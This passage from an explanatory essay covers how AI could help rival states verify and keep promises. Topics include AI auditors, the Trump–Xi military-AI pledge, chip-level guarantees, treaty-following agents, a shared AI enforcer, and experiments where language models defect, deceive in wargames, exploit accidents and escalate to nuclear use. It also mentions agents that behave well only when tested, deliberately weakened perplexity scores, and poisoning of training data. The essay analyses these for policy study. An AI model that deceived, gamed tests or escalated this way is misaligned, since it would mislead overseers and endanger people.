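The second rule would be much safer for a state that fears false accusations, but a state could defeat it by building an auditor that always cleared its owner. Under the first rule, a hostile state could build an auditor that always accused its rival. Even auditors built in good faith may make the same mistakes if their developers trained them in similar ways.

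AI auditors seem most useful for sorting through large amounts of evidence before people make a decision. They can't find an undisclosed data centre without satellite images or other outside evidence. Using AI to restrict what a state does next is a separate idea from using it to report on what the state has done. Forethought warns that technology for secret coordination could help companies fix prices or a small group plan a coup.

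### What could anyone check about the latest promises?

On 20 November 2026, the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Bessent called this one of the major achievements of Trump's trip to Asia (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). But neither side has explained how the agreement will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

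*Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Bessent as saying that superintelligence, the administration's term for advanced AI, "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". This wording may permit autonomous drones in smaller attacks, and the two governments could disagree about which actions are major.

Even a clear rule would be very hard to check. The United States might see a Chinese missile launch, but not whether an officer approved it. The same weapon might work with or without human approval, depending only on a software setting. "Involved" could also mean very little. If one officer had approved all 1,000 targets that American forces struck in the first 24 hours of their attack on Iran, that officer would have had 86 seconds for each.

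The promise could still hold for a while, because both leaders have their own reasons to keep control of their armed forces. Downs and colleagues observed that states usually keep agreements that require little of them. The promise would be harder to keep if removing the human gave one side an important advantage in speed. Each government would then have to trust the other without being able to check. They could exchange written procedures and invite observers to exercises, but these measures wouldn't show what either side would do in a war.

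The companies' promises are easier to check in some respects. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Anthropic made two other commitments, and outsiders can observe some of the three much more easily than others.

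| Anthropic's commitment | What outsiders can see | What a proper check would need |
|---|---|---|
| No general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve | Whether a new model goes on sale | An agreed test of the filters |
| No pretraining of the next model until January | Very little, since smaller experiments continue and the same chips can serve customers | Records of what the chips did |
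| A 14-day wait before using each new frontier model for capabilities research | Almost nothing, unless employees speak up | Records of internal use and a definition of capabilities research |

Verification may not matter much for such a short delay. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December 2026 that the pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. A rival would therefore lose little by wrongly believing Anthropic. Verification would matter far more for a pause of a year, or for one that rivals had agreed to match.

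OpenAI's proposal asks more of the whole industry. The Next Web reported in November 2026 that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. As a measure, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. If a model gives each correct next word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8. If it gives each a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, so a lower number means better prediction. In general, for N words to which the model gave probabilities p₁ to p<sub>N</sub>,

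perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p<sub>N</sub>)<sup>−1/N</sup>.

A single number like this would suit the neutral data centre, because inspectors could supply a secret text, the company could supply its model, and only the score would leave. But Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

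A company might do this because it benefits under the limit if its model looks weaker than it is. Suppose a model gives the correct word a probability of 80%, for a perplexity of 1.25. The company could make all the model's predictions less confident, so that the correct word is still its first choice but gets a probability of only 40%. The perplexity would then double to 2.5.

Inspectors might catch this by checking that the model they test is the one the company uses. That wouldn't answer Kaplan's other objection, that the limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. This can make a model far more capable without making it better at predicting text. Baker and colleagues warn that any technical rule has the same problem, since inspectors could verify a test score perfectly and still miss the danger it was meant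 to measure.

Kaplan published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, so the companies may still find a better measure. A limit on the total computing power used in training would be harder to game and also cover reinforcement learning. But it would need regular tightening as developers learned to build more capable models with the same number of chips.

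## Can a state use AI to make its own promises credible?

Inspections can show what a state is doing now, but a rival may worry more about what the state will do once AI has made it overwhelmingly powerful. *Demonstrating Restraint*, by L. C. R. Patell and O. E. Guest, examines how the United States could reassure rivals that it would not use a decisive strategic advantage to threaten their survival. Patell and Guest aren't sure AI could ever provide such an advantage. But a rival that believed AI could might start a preventive war, so the United States would benefit from a promise of restraint that the rival trusts.

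The promise would probably have to cover private companies too. Google DeepMind, which built the Go-playing program AlphaGo, is a private company based in London, yet Chinese military researchers linked its abilities to the power of the American state.

### Costs that an aggressive state would also pay

A promise that requires no sacrifice is weak evidence of restraint, because a state planning conquest would make it too. Patell and Guest therefore use a simple model to consider four kinds of costly signal. Suppose state A will soon gain a decisive strategic advantage. If state B attacks first, each side loses 20. If B waits, A can either leave B alone, in which case both get 0, or crush it, in which case B loses 100. A gains 50 from crushing B if it is aggressive and nothing if it is restrained, but B doesn't know which type A is. Before B decides, A can back its promise with a cost of m.

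| Kind of cost | Example | When A pays m | m needed to restrain an aggressive A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | A public pledge that would damage A's reputation if A broke it | Only if A breaks the promise | At least 50 |
| Sunk cost | Money already spent on making AI systems follow rules | Now, whatever A does later | No amount works |
| Instalment cost | Yearly spending on the same research | Later, whatever A does | No amount works |
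| Reducible cost | A deposit that A gets back if it keeps the promise | Now, with a refund for restraint | At least 50 |

Sunk and instalment costs don't affect A's later choice. An aggressive A that has paid m ends up with 50 − m if it crushes B and −m if it doesn't, so it gains 50 by crushing B whatever the value of m.

Accepting these losses doesn't reveal A's intentions either. An aggressive A would accept a loss of up to 70, because a convincing signal spares it a loss of 20 from war and later lets it gain 50. A restrained A would accept a loss of only up to 20 to avoid the war, so any loss large enough to deter an aggressive A would also deter a restrained one.

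Tied hands and deposits can work because A loses m only if it breaks its promise. If m is at least 50, an aggressive A gains nothing by crushing B. Both kinds of state would then make the same promise, and B could rely on it without knowing which kind it faced.

### When power and leaders change

A penalty that seems large today may be trivial to a state that AI has made far richer. Patell and Guest call this the power-shift problem. If A's economy grew tenfold, losing a deposit of 50 might matter no more to it than losing 5 does today. Damage to its reputation might matter less too. Voters might forgive a president for breaking a promise to an enemy, especially if they benefited, and foreign governments could do little to punish a state that no longer needed them. Patell and Guest think a country would still lose something by becoming a feared tyrant, but probably not enough to make its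 promise credible.

The type-shift problem is that a restrained government may become aggressive, either because new leaders take over or because power changes the existing ones. In the model, B prefers to attack now if it sees more than a 20% chance that A will crush it later, since a 20% chance of losing 100 is as bad as a certain loss of 20 from war. B may attack, then, even if it is sure that A's present leaders are sincere. A large enough deposit would help here too, because it would restrain a later, aggressive government unless that government valued conquest at more than the deposit.

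These problems are less severe if B is unsure that A will ever gain a decisive advantage. Suppose B thinks there is a 50% chance that such an advantage is possible, and a 50% chance that A would be the one to get it. If B is also 90% sure that A would then crush it, the overall risk is 22.5%, and B attacks. Lowering that 90% to 75% would reduce the overall risk to just under 19%, which is low enough that B doesn't attack. The promise also doesn't have to last forever if B expects to catch up.

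Several weak signals could therefore be useful together. A president could appoint officials with a record of restraint, or Congress could demand more say over the use of force. But lawmakers would have to write the rules with AI in mind. A 2014 bill on war powers covered combat by members of the armed forces that lasted more than a week, or that the president expected to last that long. A first strike by AI systems might be over in an hour and involve no troops. Yet special rules for AI weapons could backfire by suggesting to rivals that such weapons were coming.

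### Building restraint into machines

A state could go further and try to make itself unable to attack, or set up penalties that apply automatically if it does. Patell and Guest discuss several ways to do this, most of which would need new technology.

AI developers already train their models to follow model specifications, which are documents that describe how a model should behave. A specification could require a model to respect other countries' sovereignty, so that it would refuse to help plan a conquest. This signal would be easy to send, but it would be a poor guarantee. Users often find ways to make models do forbidden things, and anyone who holds a model's weights can cheaply undo its training to refuse. The model might also invent something for civilian use that the army then turns into a weapon, or help build a successor without the rule. Developers could try to make each model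 pass the rule on to every later one, but a mistake in the rule might then be impossible to correct.

Limits built into chips would be harder for a state to remove. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that checks how the chip is used. The chip could, for example, block any training run above a certain size unless the model had passed safety tests. In one version, the processor accepts new rules only if all or a large majority of the participating states have cryptographically signed them. No government, including a newly elected one, could then change the rules alone. A state that makes its own chips could still leave the agreement by building unrestricted ones, but this would take time and give its rivals a chance to respond.

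*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes how a state could secretly find a flaw that let it unlock huge numbers of chips, then refuse to sign the update that would fix the flaw, leaving it the only state free of the rules. If approval did not have to be unanimous, and any four of five states could approve an update, no single state could block a repair, but four could impose rules on the fifth. It is also hard to write rules that a chip can check. A chip can hardly detect whether it is controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone is carrying packages or bombs.

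States may disagree about what the chips should be used to guarantee. A leading state would rather promise not to undermine its rivals' nuclear deterrents, since it could then keep most of its lead. But nobody can list in advance every invention that might threaten a deterrent, and by the time one appeared, the weaker states might have no bargaining power left. They should press early for a limit on the leader's computing power, or for the ability to switch off much of its AI hardware by withholding an operating licence. That ability would give each side a less violent threat than sabotaging the other's data centres.

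### Hostages and locked weapons

Computing power could also serve as a hostage. In Patell and Guest's version, the United States would house many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. The chips can stay abroad indefinitely because their owner can go on using them, whereas an ordinary deposit has to be paid back at some point, after which the state is free to attack.

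The hostage has to be worth more than conquest, which is harder to achieve if AI makes conquest easy. The United States might also take the chips back by force. To prevent this, the host would have to destroy them as soon as an attack began, so the attacker would have to strike its rival and the host at the same time. If the host had only a 50% chance of destroying the chips in time, an aggressive state that valued conquest at 50 would have to leave chips worth 100 abroad. The owner also risks the host threatening to seize the chips over an unrelated dispute. Chips become outdated quickly, so the owner would have to keep replacing them, and it could let the hostage lose value by keeping the newest chips at home.

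Another idea is to build weapons that can fire only in defence. Eric Drexler proposed such "active shields" in *Engines of Creation* (1986). Each weapon would stay locked until its own sensors showed that an enemy had attacked. Rivals would have to be confident that the lock was real, that most of the arsenal had one, and that the state wasn't building unlocked weapons elsewhere. Governments already lock nuclear weapons against unauthorised use, but those locks stop individual officers, not the state.

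The main problem is deception. The weapon's owner could feed its sensors a fake attack to unlock it, while an enemy could hide a real attack and leave the owner defenceless. During negotiations, each side would argue for the test it secretly knew how to fool. A limit on location is easier to check, because the weapon only has to determine its own position. Patell and Guest give the example of a Minuteman nuclear missile that shuts down if it enters a rival's airspace. But that missile could not retaliate either, so it would no longer deter anyone. Location limits seem better suited to air defences and short-range drones.

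The last proposal is an automatic penalty. If sensors detected a first strike by the United States, a switch might cut power to its most important military data centres. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran worked similarly. If a party reported a serious violation to the UN Security Council, sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them suspended.

An enemy could fake evidence of an American attack to trigger this mechanism and disable the data centres just before attacking the United States. An override would protect against false alarms, but an aggressive government could use it to cancel the punishment. The more painful the penalty, the more certain the United States would want to be that nobody could trigger it by mistake. Automatic threats can also make a crisis more dangerous.

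All of these mechanisms require a state to give up control over part of its defence, and Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to agree to this today. The chip rules seem the most useful to test against that objection, because every participant would accept the same limits and none would have to disarm first.

### Agents that follow treaties

A narrower approach restricts what a state's AI agents will do on its behalf. In *Treaty-Following AI*, Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025) propose agents that loyally carry out a government's instructions but refuse to violate a particular treaty. They worry that agents which are loyal but ignore the law would make treaties less credible. Such an agent has no conscience or career to hold it back, and little reason to go to the press. It might even break a treaty without orders because it judged that this would help its government, and other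 states could not tell whether anyone had ordered it to. In experiments, people were more dishonest when they delegated tasks to machines, and the machines complied with requests to cheat far more often than human agents did.

Suppose a treaty bans cyberattacks on power grids, and an official tells an agent to get into a foreign electricity company's network. The agent might reason as follows:

1. It notices that the order may conflict with the treaty and finds the relevant article.
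2. It compares plausible readings of the article. If the text is unclear, it looks at other sources, such as the rulings of a tribunal that the treaty has set up.
3. It estimates the probability that the action would be a breach.
4. If this probability is above the limit set in the treaty, it refuses and may suggest a lawful alternative. Otherwise it goes ahead.

Fully analyzing every action would be slow and expensive, so agents might do it only in doubtful cases or reuse other agents' reasoning. Even a small permitted risk adds up when agents act so often. If an agent takes 1,000 doubtful actions a year, each with a 1% chance of breaching the treaty, it will breach the treaty about ten times a year.

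*Mind The Gap* (2026) objects that this procedure assumes a model can really reflect on the law and decide to refuse. There is some evidence for both sides. In 2025, researchers anonymously entered AI-written arguments in the Jessup competition, a well-known international law contest. The arguments earned average to superior scores, some nearly perfect, although judges found their legal analysis weaker than their organisation. But when the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis tested language models on unwritten international law, the models described the correct method but didn't use it.

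Maas and Olasunkanmi reply that states may not need agents to reason as human lawyers do. States could instead test the agents on many cases until both sides were satisfied with the answers. This standard is reasonable for ordinary disputes but weaker where the stakes are high, because an agent might behave well only when it recognised a test. Greater skill at legal reasoning doesn't remove the problem, since a very skilled agent can also invent excuses that people can't see through.

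### Who decides what the treaty means?

The agents could use the normal rules for interpreting treaties in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Under these rules, an interpreter reads the text in good faith, giving words their ordinary meaning in light of their context and the treaty's purpose. The interpreter also considers how the parties have applied the treaty since signing it.

These rules often allow more than one reading, and each government would want its agents to choose the reading that favored it. Suppose the treaty permits actions with up to a 10% chance of being a breach. State A's agents might estimate the risk of a planned operation at 5% and carry it out, while State B's agents estimate it at 40% and report a violation. Both sets of agents would have followed the treaty as they understood it.

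A state could also corrupt the evidence. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts, has published as many as 10,000 articles a day, probably to influence what language models learn. In tests, leading chatbots later repeated its false stories at least a third of the time. A similar campaign could invent a record of how states had applied a treaty. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest letting agents use only authenticated records.

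They also suggest a tribunal whose rulings would bind the agents on both sides. It could rule on hypothetical cases, so that the agents would have precedents before a crisis began. This would settle the disagreement between A's and B's agents, and it seems much better than relying on the general rules alone. But control of the tribunal would be worth fighting over, and the governments might abandon the treaty if the rulings drifted too far from what they had intended.

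Agents could also look for loopholes. An agent might argue that a treaty between governments doesn't apply to software, just as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty places no direct duties on private citizens because only states are parties to it. The treaty could close this gap by naming the agents it covers and making each state responsible for what they do. Splitting up a task is harder to prevent. If twenty agents each carry out one harmless-looking step of a cyberattack, each may correctly conclude that its own step is legal.

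The state can also get around its agents by retraining them, running different ones in a hidden data centre, giving the job to a private company, or replacing them with a new model that was never trained on the treaty. Maas and Olasunkanmi propose checking that the weights still match an approved version, and making agents connect regularly to a certified server that audits their legal judgments. As with programs that read each other's code, the assurance is only as good as the evidence that the state is really using the agent it declared.

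Treaty-following agents would probably still make some violations harder. Officials would have to prepare another system in advance, which takes time and involves people who might reveal the plan. This helps against impulsive or unauthorised breaches, but offers little protection against a government that has decided to cheat and has months to prepare.

### Will governments accept an AI that can refuse?

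An American court case shows how strongly a government may resist outside limits on its AI. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld Anthropic's exclusion from military contracts in September. The dispute began when Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic is still challenging that designation, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

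In August, a federal court in California had reached the opposite result on a parallel designation under a different law, finding that it was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

A government might accept limits on its AI in a treaty that it would reject from a supplier, especially if its rival accepts the same limits. Still, most of the mechanisms above work only if someone outside the government can block some of its AI's actions. If the Pentagon sees that power as a threat when an American company holds it, the Pentagon will be much more reluctant to share it with China.

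### Handing weapons to a shared AI

The essay *Freeing Thucydides* (2026) describes an extreme form of commitment through AI. Its title refers to the Thucydides trap, in which a declining power fights a rising one while it still can, as in the ancient war between Sparta and Athens. The essay credits the AI researcher Buck Shlegeris with the idea that AI could end such traps. Rival states would give up their "hard power", the means to force others to obey, to AI systems they all trusted, which would then permanently enforce a settlement.

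Rival states have never had an enforcer they trusted with enough power to hold them to their promises. The essay argues that an AI could be that enforcer, because it might follow fixed rules indefinitely, which no human institution can guarantee. The states' own AI systems would negotiate the terms. To build trust, the states could train the enforcer together, inspect each other's weights, or keep the weights in joint custody.

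If this worked, it would solve the commitment problem. In the earlier example of a sudden shift in power, B attacked because A could not promise to keep dividing the prize 60–40 after B became weaker. An enforcer could guarantee that division, which both states prefer to war.

The main obstacle to settling disputes by a weighted lottery, as in the proposal for a trusted war simulator, is that the loser could fight instead of accepting the result. An enforcer would also remove this obstacle, because the loser would have no weapons.

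The essay describes a gradual handover. As armies and economies become more automated, leaders will already rely on AI for vital tasks, and the same systems may advise them to accept a deal. Small agreements could then grow into larger ones. The American states created a federal government over themselves, and members of the European Union gave up some sovereignty. These precedents are encouraging but limited. The American states had just fought a war on the same side, and about 70 years later eleven states tried to leave, which led to a far bloodier war.

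### What could go wrong with a shared enforcer?

One side might sabotage the shared AI while helping to build it. Inspecting the weights might not reveal the sabotage, and every tool for checking the model also needs checking. Still, according to the essay, a deal doesn't need perfect verification and only has to be better than the alternative.

How much risk a state should accept depends heavily on that alternative. Suppose a working enforcer is worth 2 to a state, a sabotaged one −99 and continued armed peace 1. The state should then accept at most about a 1% chance of sabotage, the same limit as for a mediator. If it instead expects to lose the race and values its prospects at −50, the limit rises to about 51%. Desperate states might therefore agree to a shared AI long before it was safe.

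The settlement would also reflect the interests of whoever had power when it began. If the AI systems were loyal to leaders rather than to their countries, the leaders of the major powers could divide the world among themselves and take what belonged to everyone else. Their citizens could not rebel against a system that controlled all the weapons, and smaller states that had no part in the negotiations could not resist it either.

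Permanence makes this much worse. Past empires weakened, lost wars or fell apart when their rulers died, but the enforcer would have no rivals and could last indefinitely. The parties could limit the enforcer to preventing attacks and leave other questions open. They could also give the agreement an end date, but this would bring back part of the commitment problem. If the enforcer had to return the weapons after 20 years, a state that expected to be weaker by then would again have reason to fear its rival.

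*Freeing Thucydides* assumes that a settlement becomes attractive when nobody knows who would win the competition, but it accepts that one state may outgrow the rest before anyone signs. A leading state that expects to win has a good reason to delay. In the example, suppose A keeps the 60–40 division for one more period and B doesn't attack. A can then push B down to 5 per period, which makes the whole stream worth 915 to A. Any deal that B would accept now gives A at most 650, while A gets 550 if delay leads to war. A should therefore sign only if it thinks there is more than about a 73% chance that B will attack if A stalls.

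A reader of the essay objected that rising stakes could make uncertainty intolerable and lead to war instead of a bargain, and asked why we should expect AI to improve coordination faster than it increases the danger that someone takes everything. The essay offers only a guess that sufficiently powerful AI systems could construct such deals, and does not say when. States would probably find it easiest to agree early, while each still thinks it might lose, but they would then have to trust the shared AI when they had the least experience with it.

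A shared enforcer could bind governments only if their leaders were unable to overrule it. For now, the leading AI powers have instead promised to keep humans involved in military decisions, under an agreement that Washington announced in November 2026.

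## How do current AI models behave in dilemmas and crises?

When researchers tell language models to maximise their own points, the models nearly always defect in one-off dilemmas, but most of them cooperate when the rules reward cooperation. In simulated nuclear crises they often escalate, though how far depends on the model, the wording and what counts as winning. Newer models have replaced most of those tested, so the results are better evidence of which rules change behaviour than of what a government's own system would do.

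### Cooperation under different rules

In theory, contracts, mediators, repeated play and reputation can each support cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues tested how well they work on six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, the older GPT-4o, the small open model Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without step-by-step reasoning. The models made more than 50,000 decisions in four games:

- The prisoner's dilemma had the usual payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0.
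- In a public goods game, three players each kept a point or put it into a pot, which grew by half before they split it equally.
- In the traveller's dilemma, two players each named a price from $2 to $5. Both received the lower price, but whoever had named it gained an extra $2 and the other lost $2, so each wanted to undercut the other.
- In an investment game, one player decided whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns. (The researchers call this a trust game, but it isn't the stag hunt.)

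In the repeated games, the models could see the last three rounds. Under the reputation rules, they met a new partner each round and saw that partner's record. A fuller version also showed how the partner's earlier partners had behaved. In the games with mediators or contracts, each model proposed a mediator or contract, the models voted, and they then played under the winning proposal.

The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved. 0% is the payoff if all players defect and 100% is the payoff if all cooperate, so 80% in the prisoner's dilemma would be an average of 1.8 points.

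| Rule | All six models equally common | After selection of the best scorers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, fuller record | 23% | Not measured |
| Reputation, simpler record | 32% | Not measured |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | Almost 100% |

With no special rule, the newer models defected almost every time, whether or not they reasoned step by step. Only GPT-4o still cooperated, about half the time in most of the games, and it earned less than it would have if everyone had defected.

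The last column shows the estimated result if users kept switching to the models that scored best. The simulation began with equal numbers of each model, and the better scorers became more common over 1,000 steps. A simpler example shows why such switching helps mediators. Suppose half of a population delegates to a mediator and half always defects. Delegators get 2 from each other and 1 from defectors, for an average of 1.5, while defectors always get 1. If each group grows in proportion to its payoff, delegators make up 60% of the population after one step and 71% after two. With no mediator, unconditional cooperators average 1 and defectors 2, so the cooperators' share falls from 50% to 33% and then 17%.

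In the experiment, selection removed models that played badly under the rules. GPT-4o, for instance, sometimes identified delegating as dominant but chose at random anyway, to "stay unpredictable". The near-perfect scores are encouraging, but selection could only choose among six models with fixed behaviour, so it couldn't produce a new model that had learnt to exploit the survivors.

The models were also fairly good at writing rules. In the prisoner's dilemma, 81% of the contracts they proposed made cooperation at least weakly dominant, and in the public goods game 94% did. One good proposal was often enough, because the other models usually voted for it and then accepted it. Contracts did better than mediators at first mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to the mediators.

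Individual models' scores varied widely around the 80% average. Under contracts, Gemini without reasoning scored 114%, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated. Claude scored only 56%, partly because it was sometimes too generous to models that defected. The software enforced every contract perfectly, but rival states have no such enforcer.

Reputation worked much less well, and it did not work as theory predicts. Fuller records led to less cooperation than simpler ones. Models were less likely to cooperate with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record. Reputation also worked better when the game was less likely to continue, although a shorter future gives players less reason to protect their reputations. This is a bad sign for agreements among many states if their agents have to judge each country by how it treated others.

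Repetition sustained cooperation about equally well in the prisoner's dilemma with δ at 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9. This is less surprising because grim trigger can support cooperation whenever δ is at least 0.5. A value below 0.5 would have been a better test of whether the models understood the threat of permanent defection.

Models don't always cooperate even when trusting their partner would be enough to make cooperation the best choice. In a stag hunt, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 regularly failed to choose the better equilibrium. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) found that telling models how similar their partner was to them could increase cooperation, although similarity is a much weaker signal than the partner's code. The effect varied widely between models. In a public goods game, Gemini cooperated at high rates once the stated similarity reached 60%, while Claude stopped cooperating altogether.

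### A simulated nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne of King's College London put models in charge of two fictional nuclear superpowers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each rival and one against a copy of themselves. The 21 games lasted 329 turns in total.

In each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its rival's move. It then chose a public signal of what it would do and a private action, which could differ from the signal. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Whichever side acted more forcefully gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. An accident could make a nuclear-level action more extreme than the model had chosen, and only that model knew it was an accident.

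*King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (King's College London, 2026) highlights the models' threats, but actual use of nuclear weapons was just as common. At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lower level of nuclear escalation, and an accident raised it to all-out war.

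**Deception.** Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time at low levels of escalation. It went further than it had signalled 70% of the time at middle levels and 60% of the time at high levels. Gemini matched its signals only about half the time overall. Payne concludes that Claude built trust and then exploited it.

The timing of the signals makes this less clear. According to the study's appendix, a model saw its rival's signal only in the next turn, when it could also see what the rival had done. A false signal therefore couldn't mislead the model receiving it about the turn in which it was sent, although a record of honest signals might still affect that model's later predictions.

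Accidents happened in 86% of the games, and the models sometimes tried to exploit them. After one accident, GPT-5.2 reasoned that its rival might now think it was willing to escalate unpredictably, and called this a "madman" window. Exploiting an accident is the opposite of the contrition that did well in Wu and Axelrod's tournaments.

GPT-5.2 was restrained in games with no stated deadline but far more aggressive in games with one. The table excludes games in which a model played itself.

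| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

In one game, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns and then chose a large nuclear campaign just before the deadline. Game theory predicts this kind of behaviour near a known last round. But the deadlines came with particular scenarios, such as a threat to the regime's survival, so the experiment can't separate the effects of time pressure and higher stakes.

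**Concessions.** The list included eight conciliatory actions, from a minimal concession to surrender, and no model ever chose one. The mildest action any model took was to return to its starting position, which made up about 7% of choices. Even after a nuclear threat or attack, the other side reduced its level of escalation only 25% of the time.

The rules partly explain this. One side's territorial gain was the other's loss, so no peaceful bargain could leave both players better off, and a model that conceded would mostly have helped its rival win. But the rules can't be the whole explanation, because when GPT-5.2 played itself in one scenario, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns, even though one was slowly losing territory.

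Payne also reports that escalation was faster when both sides found each other credible. The evidence comes from the three games in which models played against themselves.

| Players | Mutual credibility | First nuclear action | Length of game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and Claude | High | Turn 4 | 7 turns |
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | High | Turn 6 | 40 turns |
| Gemini and Gemini | Low | Turn 1 | 9 turns |

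Only the Claude game fits the claim well. The two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other credible but never fought a nuclear war, and the pair with low credibility took nuclear action first. A more modest conclusion is that credibility doesn't guarantee peace, because the outcome also depends on what each side is credibly committed to doing. GPT-5.2's rivals often believed it would hold back and took advantage of this.

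### Advice on nuclear policy

Models are more likely to advise a government than to lead one, so *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tests what they recommend a state should do. The team, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios and turned them into 9,514 prompts by changing the country and adding sentences that raised the pressure. Eight American and Chinese models answered every prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

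| Decision | Scenarios | What the models recommended | Prompts with the same answer all five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far to escalate a crisis | 76 | A nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model | 43% |
| Whether to cooperate on arms control | 25 | Refusal in 41% to 72% of answers | 65% |
| How strongly to oppose another state's nuclear programme | 25 | Usually the middle option, and the strongest in at most 9% of answers | 63% |
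| Whether to seek nuclear weapons | 25 | Almost never | 99% |

The models usually stopped at threats. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its escalation answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models were far more restrained than those in Payne's games, but the two studies differ in too many ways to identify the reason.

A model's caution in a crisis didn't predict whether it would support arms control. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended no escalation more often than any other model but refused to cooperate on arms control 69% of the time. Claude was also among the least forceful in a crisis, but it refused arms control more often than five of the other seven models.

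However, the arms control questions offered only two choices, to cooperate or not. When the researchers repeated a sample with "None of the above" added, the models picked it in 14 of 24 answers and proposed conditional cooperation each time. That is usually the sensible approach to a rival that might cheat. The high refusal rates may therefore be partly due to the lack of a suitable option.

The answers also varied between runs. For 24% of the escalation prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If a model has a 20% chance of recommending a nuclear option each time, there is a 33% chance that it won't recommend one in any of five runs. An official who asks only once could easily misjudge the model's tendencies.

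The models also recommended nuclear options more often for some countries than for others, on average in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't treat this as proof of bias, since countries have different nuclear doctrines. Sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and suggested a nuclear strike raised the rate significantly for only three models, by at most about eight percentage points.

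Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) warns against using these results to rank the models for nuclear decision support. The benchmark has no correct answers, and no human experts answered the same questions, so it can't show whether a model is more or less aggressive than the advisers it might assist.

### Does escalation come from the model or the game?

Two studies from 2024 raised the first concerns about how language models behave in wargames. Rivera and colleagues put five models in charge of invented countries, and all five were prone to sudden escalation, according to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025). Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

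One possible explanation is the text that models learn from. Panda and Reddie (2026) point out in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that writing on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, with much less on how to accept defeat or end a war. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and leaders' private doubts rarely reach the training data.

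Dustin League and William Dawson of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory suspect that the escalation comes from the games instead. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a wargame between two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute, in which the AI players set their own goals and described their moves freely. They avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. But when the researchers told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

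League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and admit that they can't separate the effect of goals from that of a fixed menu of moves. They propose testing one model in one scenario a few hundred times, varying the goals and the menu separately.

Both explanations are probably partly right. In Tewolde and colleagues' experiments, models that defected without a contract often cooperated with one, so the rules strongly affect behaviour. But models also differ under identical conditions, as the benchmark's range of 8% to 23% shows. Even if the goal is the main cause, that isn't very reassuring, because a government in a real dispute may well tell its AI to win.

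Small changes in wording can also matter. Jensen and colleagues' *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when prompted to reason in Japanese instead of English. Two states could therefore get different advice from the same model because their officials speak different languages.

### Newer models

*I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026), a commentator's informal set of tests, is the closest thing to a rerun on late-2026 models. It tested versions of Claude, GPT, Grok, Mistral and Kimi. In one game, a nuclear strike scored better whatever the other side did, but both sides did far worse if both struck than if neither did. Mistral struck even when its rival had made no threat.

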